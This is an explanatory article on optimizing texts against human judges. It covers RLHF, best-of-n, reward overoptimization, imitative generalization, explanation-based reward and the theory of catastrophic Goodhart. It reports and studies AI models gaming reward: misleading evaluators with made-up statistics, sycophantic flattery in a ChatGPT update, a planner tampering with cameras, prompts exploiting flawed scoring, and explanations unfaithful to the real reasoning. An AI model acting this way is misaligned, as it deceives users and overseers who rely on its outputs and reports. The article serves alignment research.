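# Optimizing readable hypotheses and explanations against human judges

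## What it means to optimize a text against a human judge

Optimizing a text against a human judge means searching for the text that a person will rate most highly. A program produces many candidate texts, a person (or a model trained to imitate that person) scores them, and the program keeps the best-scoring ones or learns to write more like them. Companies train chatbots such as ChatGPT partly this way. More ambitiously, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have proposed searching for written hypotheses and explanations that would let people supervise systems that know more than they do. But a text can earn a high score by being right or by being persuasive, and a search that uses only the score does not distinguish between the two.

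### Why people score texts at all

A computer can check some tasks without human judgment, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or running a program against tests. But much of what people ask of language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) has no answer key. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, cite a figure of 56.4% for the share of real use that is open-ended, such as advice, brainstorming and fiction. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) makes the stronger claim that automatic checking fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks.

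Automatic substitutes for human judgment tend to be poor. ROUGE, for example, grades a summary by how much its wording overlaps with a summary that a person wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with the choices of hired readers and found that they agreed on which of two summaries was better about 57% of the time. For summaries from the team's best models, agreement fell to about 50%, the rate expected by chance. The team, at OpenAI, therefore had people judge the summaries instead.

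It helps that judging is often easier than writing. Plenty of readers who could not write a good short story can pick the better of two. Something similar seems to hold for language models. Motwani and colleagues had a small model write several stories, compare every pair and choose a winner, and the winners beat single drafts even when there were only two to choose from. (An AI model did the final grading too, so this is weak evidence about human readers.)

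Another advantage of hypotheses and explanations is that people can read them. A hypothesis is a readable text that states assumptions from which a reader can make predictions, for example "houses near a railway station sell for more than similar houses farther away". It can also be a neural network with readable notes attached. An explanation gives reasons for an answer. A reader can judge whether the claim about houses is plausible and then compare it with some sales, but can't assess the billions of numbers inside a bare network in this way. Imitative generalization, a proposal for choosing hypotheses partly by how plausible people find them, depends on readers being able to make such judgments. It is much less clear whether readers can still check a text after a strong search has selected it for pleasing them.

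### The judge and the judge's copy

The judge is the person who scores a text, or an AI where the term is "AI judge". In the summarization experiment, the judges were paid labelers who read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, then picked the better summary.

Human judging is slow and expensive. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training data took thousands of labeler hours, and training would be very slow if a person had to judge every draft. Developers therefore train a second model to predict the scores a human judge would give. It is called a reward model when it supplies the score during training. OpenAI's reward model took in a Reddit post and a summary and produced a single number. A higher number meant that the labelers were more likely to prefer that summary.

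Such a copy can be quite good. On summaries of news articles, a kind of text absent from its training, the larger of OpenAI's two main reward models agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, while labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. By that measure, the copy was about as reliable as another labeler. An important limitation is that the summaries came from a model that had never been trained to score well with the copy.

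### Two ways to search

The simpler method is best-of-n selection:

1. A language model writes n different answers to the same question.
2. The reward model scores each answer.
3. The program returns the answer with the highest score and discards the rest.

Best-of-n doesn't change the language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which is why *RewardBench 2* (2025) classes it as a way of using more computation on each answer rather than as a form of training. The method is simple and works well. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) gives the example of WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web. Choosing among only four answers significantly raised people's ratings, and choosing among 64 beat a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning.

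Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, does change the weights. It trains a model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. Stiennon and colleagues did it roughly as follows:

1. Labelers compare pairs of summaries and pick the better one in each pair.
2. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices.
3. The language model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. Then it does so again, many times over.

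Developers can return to the first step and collect new comparisons with the improved model. The OpenAI team also subtracted a penalty from the score as the model drifted from its starting point, partly to keep it from writing texts unlike any in the reward model's training data. Labelers preferred the RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a conventionally trained model ten times its size.

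Human judges are still part of the process in current systems. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic lists choosing between outputs among the jobs it gives crowd workers. In a 2025 account of how it updates ChatGPT, OpenAI describes reinforcement learning with reward signals from a variety of sources.

Both methods can apply more or less optimization pressure, which is how hard a process searches for a higher score. In best-of-n, the pressure depends on the number of candidates, so picking from 1,000 is a harder search than picking from four. In reinforcement learning, it is usually measured by how far the trained model has moved from the original. OpenAI estimated that, on tasks such as summarization, best-of-n would need around 60,000 candidates to move as far as reinforcement learning typically did before quality began to drop. This comparison is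 rough, because equal distances don't mean equal pressure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning moves much farther from the original model than best-of-n does to get the same improvement.

More pressure is not always better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a larger n makes it easier to find an answer that exploits any flaws in the reward model.

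### Three quantities that can come apart

Optimizing a text against a human judge always involves three quantities: the text's true quality, the score a person gives it, and the score given by a model trained to imitate that person. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) kept them separate in two tasks. A model either answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, or wrote a short program.

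| | Question answering | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | The answer matches the one that three to five readers settled on with no time limit | The program passes all the benchmark's tests, 34 on average |
| The person's score | A hired reader with three minutes believes the answer | A student programmer with ten minutes believes the program works |
| The copy's score | A reward model trained on other people's judgments gives a high number | The program passes the two simplest tests |

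In the question-answering task, true quality is itself a human judgment, made more slowly and by more people. This is common outside mathematics and code, where "true" often means what careful people conclude when they have enough time. In the programming task, the copy of the human judge was a fixed rule, because there was too little data to train a reward model. Wen and colleagues had noticed that their programmers mostly checked code by trying a few easy inputs, so they rewarded the model for passing easy tests. The rule's correlation with the programmers' verdicts was 0.59, nearly the 0.63 between one programmer and another. But the verdicts' correlation with actual correctness was only 0.49, so a model trained on the rule was learning what programmers believe works more than what does work.

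A standard measure of the gap between the person's score and the truth is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that a judge accepts as correct. Wen's programmers accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs written before any RLHF.

A text can also fool the reward model, which is a learned copy of the human judge, without fooling any person. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately over-optimized a model against its reward model. Given a post about a roommate who was secretly charging a guest rent, it produced a summary beginning "roommate stubbornly keeps pocketing roommate rent despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Nearly all its summaries were garbled in the same way, yet the reward model gave them high scores. Any person would reject them at a glance, so this kind of failure is fairly easy to catch.

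A persuasion exploit is a text that raises the judge's score without raising the quality the score is meant to measure, and it is harder to catch. After RLHF, one of Wen's models supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up statistics on its economic benefits. The reader assigned to check the answer wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

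Sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, can work the same way when the listener also gives the score. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a 2025 version of ChatGPT that replied "That's incredibly powerful" to a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet.

The two failures are connected because a reward model learns from people's choices, so it picks up their weaknesses along with their standards. If confident rhetoric misleads readers, a reward model that predicts their choices accurately will score it too highly, and a language model that learns to exploit this has also learned something that misleads people. Wen and colleagues expected misleading people to be harder than exploiting the reward model, since the language model trains on the reward model's score and never gets the reactions of the people who will later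 check its work.

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. According to a University of Cambridge page on its history, the law is named after Charles Goodhart, a chief adviser to the Bank of England, and began as a point about economics. The general version comes from Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about examination results in a 1997 article that FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* cites.

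Stiennon and colleagues observed the law in an earlier version of their reward model. They trained a series of models to score well on it, optimizing each harder than the last, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, the labelers liked them less and less, although the reward model predicted otherwise, and eventually its scores were inversely related to the labelers' preferences. Lambert explains that a model in this situation does get better at earning the score, on new examples as well as old, but the score no longer reflects what people wanted. This differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones.

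Goodhart's law can apply at two points, because the learned model of the judge is a proxy for the person, whose judgment is itself a proxy for the truth. Most of the mathematical work concerns the first proxy. In its post on Goodhart's law, OpenAI grants that human preferences can miss what matters, then sets the issue aside.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show what follows from a set of assumptions, even at levels of optimization pressure that no experiment has reached. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) assume that the qualities of possible answers are independent and follow a bell curve. They prove that the number of comparisons used to train the reward model limits the improvement, however extensive the search. But the simulated people in their model make only random errors, so a theorem of this kind doesn't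 cover real judges who share a bias towards a confident tone or an invented statistic.

Experiments with people can measure all three quantities directly, which makes them the most relevant evidence on persuasion. They are small because people's time is expensive. Wen and colleagues needed 150 hours of it to cover 250 questions in each task. The experiments also need an answer key to establish when a reader is wrong, so they have to use the kind of questions for which human judgment is least needed. Applying the results to questions without a key requires further argument. Some experiments involve no search and only vary the explanation that people read. These can isolate how a feature of a text affects readers, but they can't show whether an optimizer would find that feature.

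Researchers can optimize a text much harder against an AI judge than against a human one. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller copies of it, and ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 candidates, more than any team of labelers could have scored. This let them measure how the copy's score and the gold model's score diverge as optimization increases. People may not share an AI judge's particular mistakes, though, since a reward model once scored "pls halp" above a plain English summary.

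Deployed products provide evidence that laboratory studies can't, because real users give the feedback and real companies decide what to ship. OpenAI released the sycophantic ChatGPT update on April 25, 2025 and withdrew it three days later. By Lambert's account, the update had done well on standard benchmarks and users in trials had preferred it, so sycophancy can get past a major developer's checks. The causes are harder to identify, because OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into a single update.

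## Two proposals: imitative generalization and explanation-based reward

Imitative generalization began as a response to questions whose answers people can't check. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, set out the problem in a series of posts in 2020, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) goes through his argument post by post. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict what Alice will say. The developer can check every prediction against what she actually says. To predict her well, the model may build a detailed representation of her thoughts, but nobody can check an answer to "What is Alice thinking?" in the same way.

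Christiano called information of this kind inaccessible. People can't check it themselves, and a model that learns to answer checkable questions doesn't automatically report it. In one pair of his examples, which applies directly to written explanations, people can find out whether an argument is convincing, but whether it is correct may be inaccessible.

If a developer trains the model on checkable questions and hopes that it answers the others honestly, two quite different models might emerge, since both would earn the same score in training. An honest model reports what it has worked out about Alice. A pleasing model gives whatever answer would look best to the people training it. The two agree on checkable questions, where the true answer looks best, but they can diverge on other questions without anyone noticing.

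Christiano suspected that training might well produce the pleasing model. That model only has to swap one question for another and reuse the machinery it already has for prediction, whereas the honest model needs extra machinery to translate its representation of Alice into words, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions more easily than complicated ones. He saw some hope in the possibility that honest answers take less computation, since the pleasing model has to compute the truth and then compute what to say. Rewarding plausible-sounding answers doesn't solve the problem because, as *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* points out, a description can seem plausible to people in many ways while having little to do with the truth.

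*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the danger with a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions could tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model may represent the tampering internally, but people who see only the footage would approve the plan.

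Christiano argued against avoiding these problems by relying only on results that people can check. He imagined a company that runs entirely on easily measured results. It would let its code decay and use up its customers' goodwill, because neither shows up in the measurements.

Christiano traced the problem to the network's prior. A learner's prior is what it expects before it sees any data, and it determines which rule the learner chooses when several fit the data equally well. A network's prior comes from its architecture and training method, which make some functions easier to learn than others, and we have no particular reason to expect it to match what people believe. He was unsure how much this would matter in practice, but considered it serious enough to address directly by giving the system a human prior instead.

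### The learning-the-prior objective

D is the set of questions with known answers, and D′ is the set of questions that people want answered. In Christiano's example, D might contain forecasts from the last few years along with what happened, and D′ might contain questions about the coming years that matter for planning.

If D is short, someone can read all of it, learn from it and forecast the answers to D′ without machine learning. If D′ is too long for people to get through, they can answer a random sample of it, and a developer can train a model on those answers to predict how they would answer the rest. The hard case is a D with billions of examples, which nobody can read. Christiano proposed having a program search for a few pages of background material that condense the lessons of D, and then having people forecast using those pages. He called this learning the prior. The pages might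 contain rules for extrapolating trends, assumptions about the world and estimates of important quantities.

The program looks for the background material that maximizes

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), with the sum running over every pair (x, y) in D.

- z is the hypothesis, here the pages of background material.
- Prior(z) is the human prior, the probability that a person gives to z before seeing how well it fits the data.
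- x is a question in D, and y is its known answer.
- P(y | x, z) is the human likelihood, the probability that a person gives to the answer y when told to assume that z is true.
- z* (pronounced "z star") is the hypothesis with the highest total.

The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls. A hypothesis therefore loses points for being implausible and for each known answer it makes unlikely.

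The formula is Bayes' rule in a different form. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data:

P(z | D) = Prior(z) × P(D | z) / P(D).

Suppose that the examples in D are independent given z. Then P(D | z) is the product of the probabilities P(y | x, z), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. P(D) is the same for every hypothesis, so dropping it doesn't change which hypothesis scores highest, and the remaining terms are Christiano's objective. So z* is the hypothesis that a person would find most probable after reading all of D, if anyone could read that much. But the independence assumption requires z to include any information that one example gives about another.

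Developers can't ask people for their final beliefs directly, because people would have to read D to form them. The objective breaks the task into pieces small enough for a person. The person judges how plausible z is and what z implies about one question at a time, and a computer adds up the judgments.

There is some disagreement over whether z* is a single best guess. Christiano wanted z to express a range of beliefs, for example that each infected person passes a disease on to between two and three others. *Notes on Learning the Prior* acknowledges this but concludes that in every concrete description, the scheme amounts to picking the most probable hypothesis.

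### The procedure, step by step

Beth Barnes worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI and gave it the name imitative generalization. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, lays out a simplified version:

1. People judge how plausible various hypotheses are. They also judge how likely particular answers are, assuming that a given hypothesis is true.
2. Developers train two models on these judgments, a learned copy of the human prior and a learned copy of the human likelihood.
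3. A program searches for the z that gets the highest total from the two copies.
4. While the search runs, people judge the hypotheses it has reached, and developers retrain the copies on those judgments.
5. People receive the winning hypothesis, z*, and use it to answer a sample of the new questions in D′.
6. Developers train a final model to imitate those answers, then use it on the rest of D′.

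People are bad at assigning a numerical probability to a long document. Barnes would therefore show them two hypotheses, ask which is more likely, and fit the copy of the prior to their choices. OpenAI's labelers similarly chose between two summaries.

The retraining in step 4 is meant to keep the copies accurate on the new kinds of text that the search produces, so that the search doesn't settle on something like the garbled summary about the roommate. If the people themselves rate a z too highly, retraining can't correct that.

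Steps 5 and 6 deal with distribution shift, which occurs when a model has to answer questions of a different kind from those it trained on. Ordinary machine learning trains a network on D and then runs it on D′, so the network's prior determines what carries over from D to D′. In imitative generalization, people read z* and apply what they learn to D′. The final model trains on a random sample of D′ and answers the rest, so it only has to generalize to questions of the same kind. People can also spot-check its answers, because they can use z* to answer any of these questions themselves.

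This protection has limits, several of which Christiano accepted when readers raised them. Good performance on a random sample guarantees good performance on average, but it doesn't rule out a disastrous answer too rare to appear in the sample. An image classifier built this way would also remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to cause a mistake. And the network's prior would still have some influence, since two architectures trained on the same human answers would fill in the gaps slightly differently.

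The final model is also only as good as the people it imitates. Christiano noted that someone with a few pages of notes would do worse than someone who had spent years practising on D. The scheme therefore needs either a much richer z or better ways for people to use it.

### The husky example

Barnes illustrates the procedure with photographs of dogs. The labelers know roughly what dogs are like but can't identify the breeds, and no guidebook exists. Every husky in the training set D happens to be standing on snow, but some huskies in D′ are on grass. The hypothesis z is a set of written instructions for labeling the photos.

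Two instructions fit the training photos equally well: "a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog" and "if the ground is white, the dog is a husky". As an illustration, suppose D contains twenty photos of huskies, and a person following either instruction gives each correct label a probability of 0.9. The natural logarithm of 0.9 is about −0.105, so the twenty photos contribute about −2.11 to each instruction's total.

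| | "Wolf-like dog" | "White ground" |
|---|---|---|
| Log prior | −2 | −9 |
| Log likelihood of the twenty labels | −2.11 | −2.11 |
| Total | −4.11 | −11.11 |
| Probability of "husky" for a husky on grass | 0.9 | 0.05 |

Both instructions fit the data equally well, but the human prior favors the wolf-like description because people expect the name of a breed to depend on the dog, not the ground. A gap of 7 in log probability makes that description about 1,100 times as probable as the white-ground rule. Labelers who are given the wolf-like description then correctly label a photo of a husky on grass. A network fitted to the same twenty photos might have learned either rule, since nothing in its architecture favors the wolf-like description.

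The example favors the wolf-like description by assuming that both hypotheses fit equally well. People can more easily see that the ground is white than decide whether a dog looks like a wolf, so a person following the white-ground rule might be 99% sure of each label. That wouldn't change the result with twenty photos, but the prior counts only once while the fit counts for every photo, so the white-ground rule would overtake the description at 74 photos. A single husky on grass in the training set would do a lot to prevent this, since it would cancel the advantage the rule had gained from about thirty photos on snow.

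The scheme is for patterns too complicated for people to work out from a few examples. Barnes grants that nobody would use it on dogs, where developers would instead give the labelers a breed guide or let them study D and write their own.

In those cases it is harder to trust the human prior. A commenter on Barnes's post objected that people are very bad at judging the plausibility of even simple statements about the world, which is the main reason they need science. Barnes replied that science mostly supplies more data, and that scientists still need a prior to choose among the endless theories that fit it. She also argued that people have nothing better to use than their own prior, because if they trusted the network's prior more, they could adopt it. The commenter also worried about how anyone could assign a probability to a long list of large claims that interact with each other. Barnes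 answered that people might only need to judge whether a given change makes the list more or less plausible, but she wasn't sure how much of an obstacle this difficulty would be.

### What form the hypothesis can take

A set of labeling instructions is an easy hypothesis to read. For harder subjects, the hypothesis z must contain everything a neural network could learn from the data, in a form that people can understand and a program can search efficiently.

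#### Plain text

People already know how to read text, but in 2021 Barnes saw three difficulties with it. A long text takes too long to read, and a program can't search over text with the gradual numerical adjustments used to train a network. Her biggest concern was that words may be a very inefficient way to convey some kinds of knowledge. For example, explaining how to recognize a breed is harder than showing someone a few pictures, and it isn't clear what written instructions would help a person predict how a protein folds.

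Searching over text has become much more practical since then. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used the GEPA method to find instructions that help a language model score well on a task. The model attempts a batch of tasks under the current instructions. A stronger model reads the attempts and their scores, then rewrites the instructions. If the new version scores better on the same batch, the program tries it on a separate set of tasks and adds it to a pool of candidates for further rewriting. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts as GEPA before it stopped improving.

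However, Biddulph reports in his post on the work, *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, that in two of the three tasks, no readable instructions matched the score from changing the model's weights with reinforcement learning. He suggests that some strategies may be inherently hard to put into words, which was also Barnes's concern.

GEPA also lacks the human part of imitative generalization. A language model followed the instructions, and nobody scored them for plausibility during the search. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately put flaws in their scoring rules, and the search found instructions with passages that exploited them. They then had a language model, standing in for a human editor, delete those passages. The edited instructions led to less exploitation and better performance on what the researchers wanted. This editing did roughly the job of the human prior, but after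 the search instead of during it.

Without a prior, a search over text may return nothing a person can read. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) note in *BayesPrompt* that searching for the prompt that makes a desired answer most probable consistently produces unintelligible strings. They treated the search as Bayesian inference over prompts and obtained prompts that were both effective and readable. Readability is a much weaker requirement than plausibility, but it has to be met first.

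*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) is closer to Barnes's scheme. It fits a prior over hypotheses in ordinary language to people's judgments, without asking anyone to write a hypothesis down. To measure how well a hypothesis fits the data, the system translates it into Python and runs it. This removes the need for a human likelihood, but it only works for hypotheses precise enough to become code, which rules out ones like "looks quite like a wolf".

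Christiano and Barnes both suggested that a model could learn to propose or improve candidate hypotheses by imitating human demonstrations. Today a developer would probably ask a language model to write them. But *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2025) found that the hypotheses language models write come mainly from the models' priors. Removing the examples hardly reduced the quality of the hypotheses, and the priors were hard to override even when the labels were flipped. The search can still reject a candidate that fits D badly, but it can't find a surprising true hypothesis if the model never proposes it.

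#### A network with annotations

In another version, z is a neural network with attached notes describing what its parts do. A note might read "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The program adjusts the network and its notes together to find a combination that people find plausible and that helps them label the training photos correctly. It can start from a network already trained on D, which will contain many useful features.

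People can then leave some of the work to the network. Barnes gives the example of a blind person labeling photos. Text instructions alone would have to explain how to calculate edges and shapes from individual pixels, but with an annotated network, the person only needs to know that the detectors for pointed ears, a tail and a fluffy coat are active.

The notes have to be true for this to work, and the two terms of the objective catch different errors. Suppose a note describes a "pointed ear detector" that really responds to boats. People who rely on the note will mislabel dogs, which lowers the human likelihood. A snow detector with the note "husky detector" is more dangerous, because the note leads people to the right answer on every training photo, so only the human prior can count against it. A person who looks at the network's structure would see that the supposed husky detector takes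 no input from ears, tail or coat, and would find the note implausible.

Barnes compares this version with Microscope AI, an idea from Chris Olah, who researches interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Under Microscope AI, researchers train a network, examine what it has learned and use the knowledge themselves instead of deploying the network. This avoids deploying anything like an agent and lets them inspect each piece of knowledge before relying on it. Both proposals need a form in which people can understand everything a network has learned. Microscope AI extracts knowledge in that form from a trained network, while imitative generalization searches for it directly. A small example suggests that the idea isn't hopeless. Barnes reports that the OpenAI team behind a tool for visualizing image networks learned a lot from it about telling dog breeds apart. But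 people are good at recognizing dogs by sight, and it remains unclear what annotations would let someone follow a computation about proteins.

#### A text too large to read

Christiano at first preferred a far larger z, such as a library of facts and rules of thumb, perhaps trillions of words long. A second model would represent this text without writing it all out, for example by producing the word at any position on request. People would consult it through assistants, such as two AI debaters who quote short passages, or through a hierarchy of summaries that ends in one short enough to read.

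*Notes on Learning the Prior* argues that such a library would be easier to use than to evaluate, because answering one question may take only a few passages, while judging whether the library is plausible means taking all of it into account, including parts nobody has looked at.

About a year after his original post, Christiano wrote that he had "generally moved away from that kind of perspective". He now expected z to reflect the structure of the ordinary network it has to compete with. In April 2022 Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, also thought that z would probably be a network's weights. If they are right, imitative generalization largely turns back into Microscope AI, and its prospects depend on progress in interpretability.

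### Barnes's verdict

Barnes discussed the proposal in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on risks from AI. She didn't think she and her colleagues had "anything in mind here that actually seems like it would work". But she thought it was the right sort of direction, and that one could describe completely impractical versions that would do roughly the right thing. She described Christiano as vaguely optimistic.

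Barnes described the main difficulty as finding something that people can understand and that is about as easy to optimize as a large neural network. One troublesome hypothesis is "copy the output of this big neural network". It fits the training data very well, but people would still have to trust a network on questions they can't check. Barnes wanted the human prior to count against this hypothesis, so that one exposing more of the network's structure would score higher.

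The husky example shows how demanding this is. Suppose that D has 10,000 photos, that the network gives each correct label a probability of 0.999, and that people with a written guide give it 0.9. The network's advantage in fit is about 1,044. To overcome it, people would have to give "trust the network" a prior probability with more than 450 zeros after the decimal point, which no sensible person would do. With a lot of data, then, the human prior can only choose among hypotheses that fit almost equally well, so a readable hypothesis has to be nearly as accurate as the unreadable network before the prior makes a difference.

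By the end of 2021, Christiano was trying a different approach to the underlying problem. He described on the AXRP podcast an AI system that represents the world as atoms bouncing around. When asked about cats, the system might report whether a person would say there is a cat rather than whether there is one. He was looking for a training objective that would yield a translation between the system's concepts and people's, so that the system could keep its own way of representing the world.

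### Rewarding the explanation itself

Explanation-based reward is a much simpler proposal, in which the developer rewards a model partly for how good a judge finds its explanation. A reader raised it in the comments under Barnes's post, suggesting that a developer train an oracle (a system that only answers questions) to predict the future and explain its reasoning. The developer would reward correct predictions and penalize explanations that "sound fishy". The reader asked whether this differed in any important way from imitative generalization.

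The reward for each question would look something like this, where w sets how much the explanation counts:

reward = accuracy of the prediction + w × the judge's score for the explanation.

Explanation-based reward is attractive because the oracle can be an ordinary network, so nobody has to search for a readable z or make predictions with it. A developer could train a copy of the judge to score the explanations and then use standard reinforcement learning. The scheme also appears to include the same two tests as imitative generalization, one against the data and one for plausibility.

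Barnes replied that nothing forces the explanation to match the reasoning the oracle actually uses, so a good explanation doesn't tell people how the oracle will behave on new questions. In imitative generalization, by contrast, people test z by making predictions with it.

Suppose the oracle in the husky example has learned to look for white ground, but writes, "This is a husky because it has a thick coat and pointed ears." On the training photos, its labels are all correct and the judge accepts the explanation. Then it mislabels a husky on grass, because the explanation never influenced the label. If the same sentence about coats and ears were part of z, labelers would use it to label the new photo and would get it right.

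One task in Biddulph and Carroll's experiments provides some evidence for this distinction. Simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true, and a summary of past conversations showed whether each user tended to trust AI uncritically. The scoring rule rewarded the model for agreeing with trusting users and for answering skeptical users sensibly. Models trained by reinforcement learning wrote out some reasoning before answering, but it rarely mentioned why they treated the two kinds of user differently. When GEPA found the same strategy, the written instructions explicitly told the model to check the user's history, debunk the ideas of skeptics and validate those of believers. The instructions had to contain the strategy in some form, because they were the only thing the search could change.

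The comparison doesn't test explanation-based reward, since nobody scored the models' reasoning for how good it sounded. The researchers also picked tasks that a model can exploit without written reasoning, and in most of the GEPA runs they told the rewriting model to look for exploits. They report that the instructions still revealed more than the reasoning when the rewriting model wasn't told to do this. Even so, the comparison is a clear case where the text accompanying an answer leaves out the real basis for it, while the text controlling the answer reveals that basis.

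Text can also control behavior without describing it. In the same task, Biddulph found that an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model endorse users' delusions, even after the editing model had removed the main description of the strategy. A person following z would probably not react to stray words this way, which is one reason to have people make the predictions. But people also respond to wording, so they may not use only the literal content of what they read.

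A developer could apply the test by use to explanation-based reward. Someone who hasn't seen the oracle's answer would try to predict it from the explanation, and the oracle would get no reward if they failed. An explanation that doesn't support its conclusion would then score badly. However, the oracle that relies on white ground would still pass on every training photo, because the thick coat and pointed ears it cites do indicate a husky. To prevent this, the developer would have to use the reader's answer instead of the oracle's, which would make the method close to imitative generalization.

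Testing z by using it can also leave parts of it unchecked, because people can only test it on questions with known answers. Suppose someone adds this sentence to the labeling instructions: "A wolf-like dog on grass is never a husky." No training photo shows a wolf-like dog on grass, so the sentence doesn't affect the human likelihood, but people following it would mislabel every husky on grass in D′. The only thing that counts against the sentence is that people find it implausible, and a search that scores well by pleasing people has many chances to find a version that seems plausible to them.

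## Theoretical arguments that optimization finds the judge's errors

A judge can be right on average and still be badly wrong about the text it scores highest. Suppose a program produces 1,000 texts, and each text's score is its quality plus the judge's error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the judge's error on a randomly chosen text averages zero.

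The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the highest-scoring text scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of that score. The text's quality is about 2.29, and the judge overrates it by the same amount. A program that could select on quality directly would have found a text of quality about 3.24.

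More generally, the expected quality of a text with score s is

s × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the judge's errors have three times the standard deviation of quality, the top score among 1,000 texts is about 10.25, and only a tenth of it comes from quality.

Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worse than estimated. A judge can correct for this by discounting the scores. In the first example, halving every score gives an accurate estimate of the winner's quality, but it doesn't change the ranking, so the same text still wins. Discounting improves the choice only if the judge knows which texts are harder to assess and discounts those more heavily, for example eloquent texts more than dry ones.

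In this model, the winner is still much better than a random text, and picking the best of a million raises its quality to about 3.44. So selection alone can't explain why labelers in the summarization experiment liked heavily optimized summaries less than lightly optimized ones. That result requires either some errors far larger than a bell curve allows or errors that depend on quality.

### When a few errors are enormous

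*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines heavy-tailed errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth is heavy-tailed, unlike height. If two people's heights add up to four meters, both are probably tall, but if their fortunes add up to ten billion dollars, probably only one of them is a billionaire. Similarly, when errors are heavy-tailed and quality isn't, a very high score almost always comes from a huge error on a text of ordinary quality.

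The table compares normal errors with errors from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed distribution that Kwa and colleagues use as an example. Quality is standard normal throughout.

| | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal errors: winner's score | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Normal errors: winner's quality | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Heavy-tailed errors: winner's score | about 14 | about 140 |
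| Heavy-tailed errors: winner's quality | about 0.35 | about 0.035 |

With heavy-tailed errors, searching a thousand times as many texts multiplies the winning score by ten and removes most of the remaining quality. More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove that if error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of texts scoring above a threshold falls back to the average for all texts as the threshold rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. The name is a little misleading, because these texts are on average no worse than random ones. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead grows without bound.

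Developers usually try to limit the damage from errors with a penalty for straying from the original model. They measure the distance with the KL divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the probability that the original model writes the text x, and P(x) is the probability that the trained model does. The sum runs over all possible texts. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained model favors texts that the original would rarely write.

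This penalty may not help when errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any target average score and any limit on the divergence, some model reaches the target within the limit. It behaves like the original nearly all the time and occasionally produces a text with an enormous score. Suppose the errors follow the t-distribution from the table. A model that produces a text with an error above 1,000 in 1% of its answers raises its average score by at least 10, at a divergence of only about 0.15. If it instead produces a text with an error above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 answers, it gains at least as much at a divergence of about 0.0003. With standard normal errors, raising the average error by 10 requires a divergence of at least 50. For comparison, choosing the best of 1,000 answers produces a divergence of about 5.9.

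The penalty is small because a divergence weights each change by how often it occurs. Extreme texts are rare under the original model, but if the distribution is heavy-tailed, they aren't so rare that producing one occasionally adds much to the penalty. Nearly all of this model's answers are ones the original would have given, so users see no improvement even though the average score is very high.

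The proof shows that such models exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a penalty would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, perhaps with real gains in quality. They worry more about training with a fixed cap on divergence. Suppose that a model can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the scoring, and how extreme each exploit is. Once exploits supply most of the score, the model scores highest by making them more extreme, and it can offset the extra divergence by letting its ordinary answers move back towards the original model's.

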